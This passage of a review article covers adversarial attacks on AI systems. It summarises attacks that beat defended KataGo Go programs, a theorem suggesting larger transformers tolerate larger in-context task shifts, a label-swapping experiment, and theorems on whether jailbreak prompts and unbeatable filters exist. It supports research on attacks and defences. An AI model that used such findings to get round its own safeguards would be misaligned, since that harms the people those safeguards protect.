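Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three attempts to remove the weakness. KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. The researchers trained another version over nine rounds, and in each round an attacker looked for a new way to win and KataGo then trained against it. They also built a Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network.

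The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training, but newly trained attackers still beat them. In the table, search steps measure how far the defended program looks ahead before each move, and 64 steps are enough for superhuman play.

| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing power as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions from the attack, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
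| Positions from the attack, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | not stated |
| Nine rounds of training, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds of training, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

The first of these attackers used a new trick that made KataGo give away two stones for no good reason. The others used variations of the ring. People could hardly tell the variations apart, but KataGo did not transfer what it had learned from one to the next. The program built on a vision transformer had the same weakness, so the original type of network was not the cause. *Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR.AI's summary of the work, also concludes that robustness to past attacks did not carry over to new ones.

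The defences gave some protection. Attackers generally won less often when the defended program searched further ahead, and at high search, beating the version trained for nine rounds took more computing power than beating the original.

Go is also a useful test because the rules decide who has won, so no judge model can distort the result. But it does not prove that failures must remain, because Go is a finite game and a program that never makes a losing mistake is possible in principle. Tseng and colleagues think substantial design changes may make robust Go programs possible. They tested programs from 2024 or earlier, so their results do not show whether anyone has since built one.

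### A theorem in favour of larger models

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, prove a result that suggests the opposite. They study how well a model learns a task from examples in its prompt when an attacker can shift the tasks away from the expected ones.

Their model is a much simplified transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. It has a single layer and has to predict a number from d input variables. Let ρ be the size of the attacker's shift, N the number of examples, and m the size of each attention head, which serves as the measure of capacity. The average loss under the worst shift of size ρ is at most

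ordinary loss + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + smaller terms,

where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on ρ, m or N. If m becomes four times larger, ρ can double without increasing the second term. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shift a model can safely tolerate grows as √m. But the third term does not shrink as m grows, so this formula guarantees such growth only while the second term is the more important one. After that, the model also needs more examples.

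The researchers tested whether real language models follow the same trend, using 21 models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters. The prompts contained labelled examples, such as sentences marked safe or unsafe, and the researchers swapped some of the labels. They defined tolerance as the largest share of swapped labels at which the model was still right more than 70% of the time. With eight examples, tolerance rose from 0.44 for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 with 1.5 billion and 0.59 with 3 billion. But with four examples, it fell from 0.60 with 3 billion parameters to 0.57 with 7 billion. In another family, a model with 590 million parameters tolerated more swapped labels than one with 1.3 billion.

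These figures are weak evidence for the theorem. The researchers swapped at most half of the labels, so a tolerance of 0.59 can't have been measured directly. When half of the labels are wrong at random, the examples no longer show which label is correct, and a model that still answers correctly must be relying on what it learned in training. Models that could not learn from correct examples had almost no tolerance for wrong labels, but this follows largely from the definition, since a model that scores below 70% with correct labels cannot stay above 70% with wrong ones.

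Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover the kind of attention modern chatbots use and that they did not test real adversarial prompts. Their result also does not contradict the one by Wolf and colleagues, because a larger model could withstand a stronger attack and still fail under an even stronger one. The empirical studies of model size are consistent with this: larger models often took more effort to attack, but attacks still succeeded.

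### What each theorem settles

The theorems answer different questions, and most of them concern existence.

| Result | Existence | Frequency | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | A failing prompt exists if a distinct bad component survives | Not addressed | Limits the length of the prompt but not the effort of finding it |
| Su and colleagues | A jailbreak probably exists if rewording can shift the answers far enough | Not addressed | Not addressed |
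| *LLM Censorship* | No filter that judges meaning is right in every possible case | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Ball and colleagues | Some models have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can recognise | Not addressed | Such prompts are cheap to produce, but only for the models in the proof |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Errors lie near most points if the error rate is above zero | Takes the error rate as given | Limits the distance to an error but not the effort of finding it |
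| Zhang and colleagues | Does not rule out individual failures | Limits the average loss under a shift of a given size | Larger models may require a larger shift |

None of these results proves that every useful chatbot, with all its safeguards, must have a prompt that has at least, for example, a 1% chance of producing dangerous help. The only result that needs almost no assumptions is that an unfiltered model gives every possible text some probability, which can be far too small to matter.

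No one has proved that a useful chatbot without failures is possible, either. Gilmer and colleagues could check the coefficients of the network that separated the two spheres perfectly and confirm that no errors remained, because its task had an exact mathematical definition. Nobody has a comparable definition of harmful help to check a chatbot against.
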